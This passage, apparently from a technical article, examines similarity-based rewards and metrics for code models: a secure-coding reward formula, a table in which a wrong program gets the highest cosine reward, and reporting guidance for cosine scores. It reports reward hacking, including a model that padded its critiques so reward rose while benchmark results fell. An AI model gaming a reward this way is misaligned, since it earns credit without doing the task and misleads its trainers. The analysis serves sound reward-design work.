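The format term is 1 for correct formatting. The security term is 2 if a trained detector finds no flaw and 0 if it does. The length term is 1 if the number of lines has changed only moderately, and falls to −2 for drastic changes. A well-formatted, secure program of suitable length with a tree similarity of 0.9 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1.9 = 7.8. Lowering the tree similarity to 0.4 reduces the score to 6.8. A close copy that still has the security flaw scores only 2, because the last term becomes zero.

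Removing the tree term from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered the functionality score by 5.55 percentage points, so the term helped preserve what the code did. But removing it also raised the share of secure programs by 1.97 points, and raised a combined score, which credits secure programs according to how well they work, by 0.54 points. Keeping the code close to its old structure apparently prevented some security fixes as well as some mistakes.

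### What a model can gain by imitating form

In the summing task from the earlier sections, a similarity reward can reinforce the wrong programs. Suppose a model writes the four programs below, and the reward for each is its single-token cosine with the reference loop. Training depends on how far each reward is above or below the average of 0.78.

| Program | Cosine reward | Difference from average | With a test reward |
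|---|---|---|---|
| A, stops one number early (wrong) | 0.97 | +0.19 | −0.75 |
| B, formula (correct) | 0.65 | −0.13 | +0.25 |
| C, new names (correct) | 0.55 | −0.23 | +0.25 |
| D, extra variable (correct) | 0.95 | +0.17 | +0.25 |

The wrong program gets the strongest encouragement, and training makes two of the correct ones less likely.

A model trained to imitate reference code may learn the right libraries, function names and layout, but it can also earn reward without solving the task. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) uses a cosine reward that averages the cosine between sentence embeddings of the candidate and reference with a second similarity signal. The study treats higher similarity as evidence that the reward shaped the model's code as intended. But training should raise the rewarded score, and that rise does not show that more programs give the right answer.

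A reward based on recall encourages padding. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for how much of a human critique its own critique covered. The model learned to write far too many points, and its reward rose during training while its benchmark results fell. The tree similarity in the secure-coding system has the same weakness, because extra code does not lower it, but the length term limits how much a model can add.

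*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on running the code whenever possible and using similarity only as a supplement. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) describes a method for cases with neither tests nor references. It groups a model's own samples by their normalised syntax trees and selects a target from them, then uses text similarity to that target to give a graded reward. Text similarity affects the choice of target only if the samples do not parse.

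### What to report with a cosine score

A report of a cosine score should state five things:

1. How the tool builds the vectors. For count vectors, this means what it counts and how it weights the counts. For embeddings, it means the model, the layer, the method of combining token vectors and the length limit.
2. How the tool normalises the code, including which names it replaces and what it does with candidates that are empty or do not parse. The number of such candidates also belongs in the report.
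3. How many references each task has, and whether the score is the best match or an average.
4. The mean and spread of the scores for unrelated programs, measured with the same settings, language and number of references.
5. How well the score agrees with test results on a sample of the candidates.

The last item requires tests for some tasks, even when most have none. The evaluator can choose tasks at random, write tests for them and run several candidates for each. To calculate the AUC, the evaluator should compare candidates for the same task if the score will be used to choose among answers, and candidates from different tasks if one cut-off will apply to all tasks. If the score will be used to compare models, the evaluator should also check whether the model with the higher average cosine passes more tests in the sample.

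The sample must be large enough to distinguish the AUC from 0.5, the value expected from random scores. With 25 passing and 25 failing programs, an AUC of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.76, which includes 0.5. With 100 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.52 to 0.68. These figures treat the programs as independent, so a sample with many answers to a few tasks needs to be larger. If the interval still includes 0.5, the evaluator can report the cosine as a measure of resemblance to the reference code but has no evidence that it indicates correctness.
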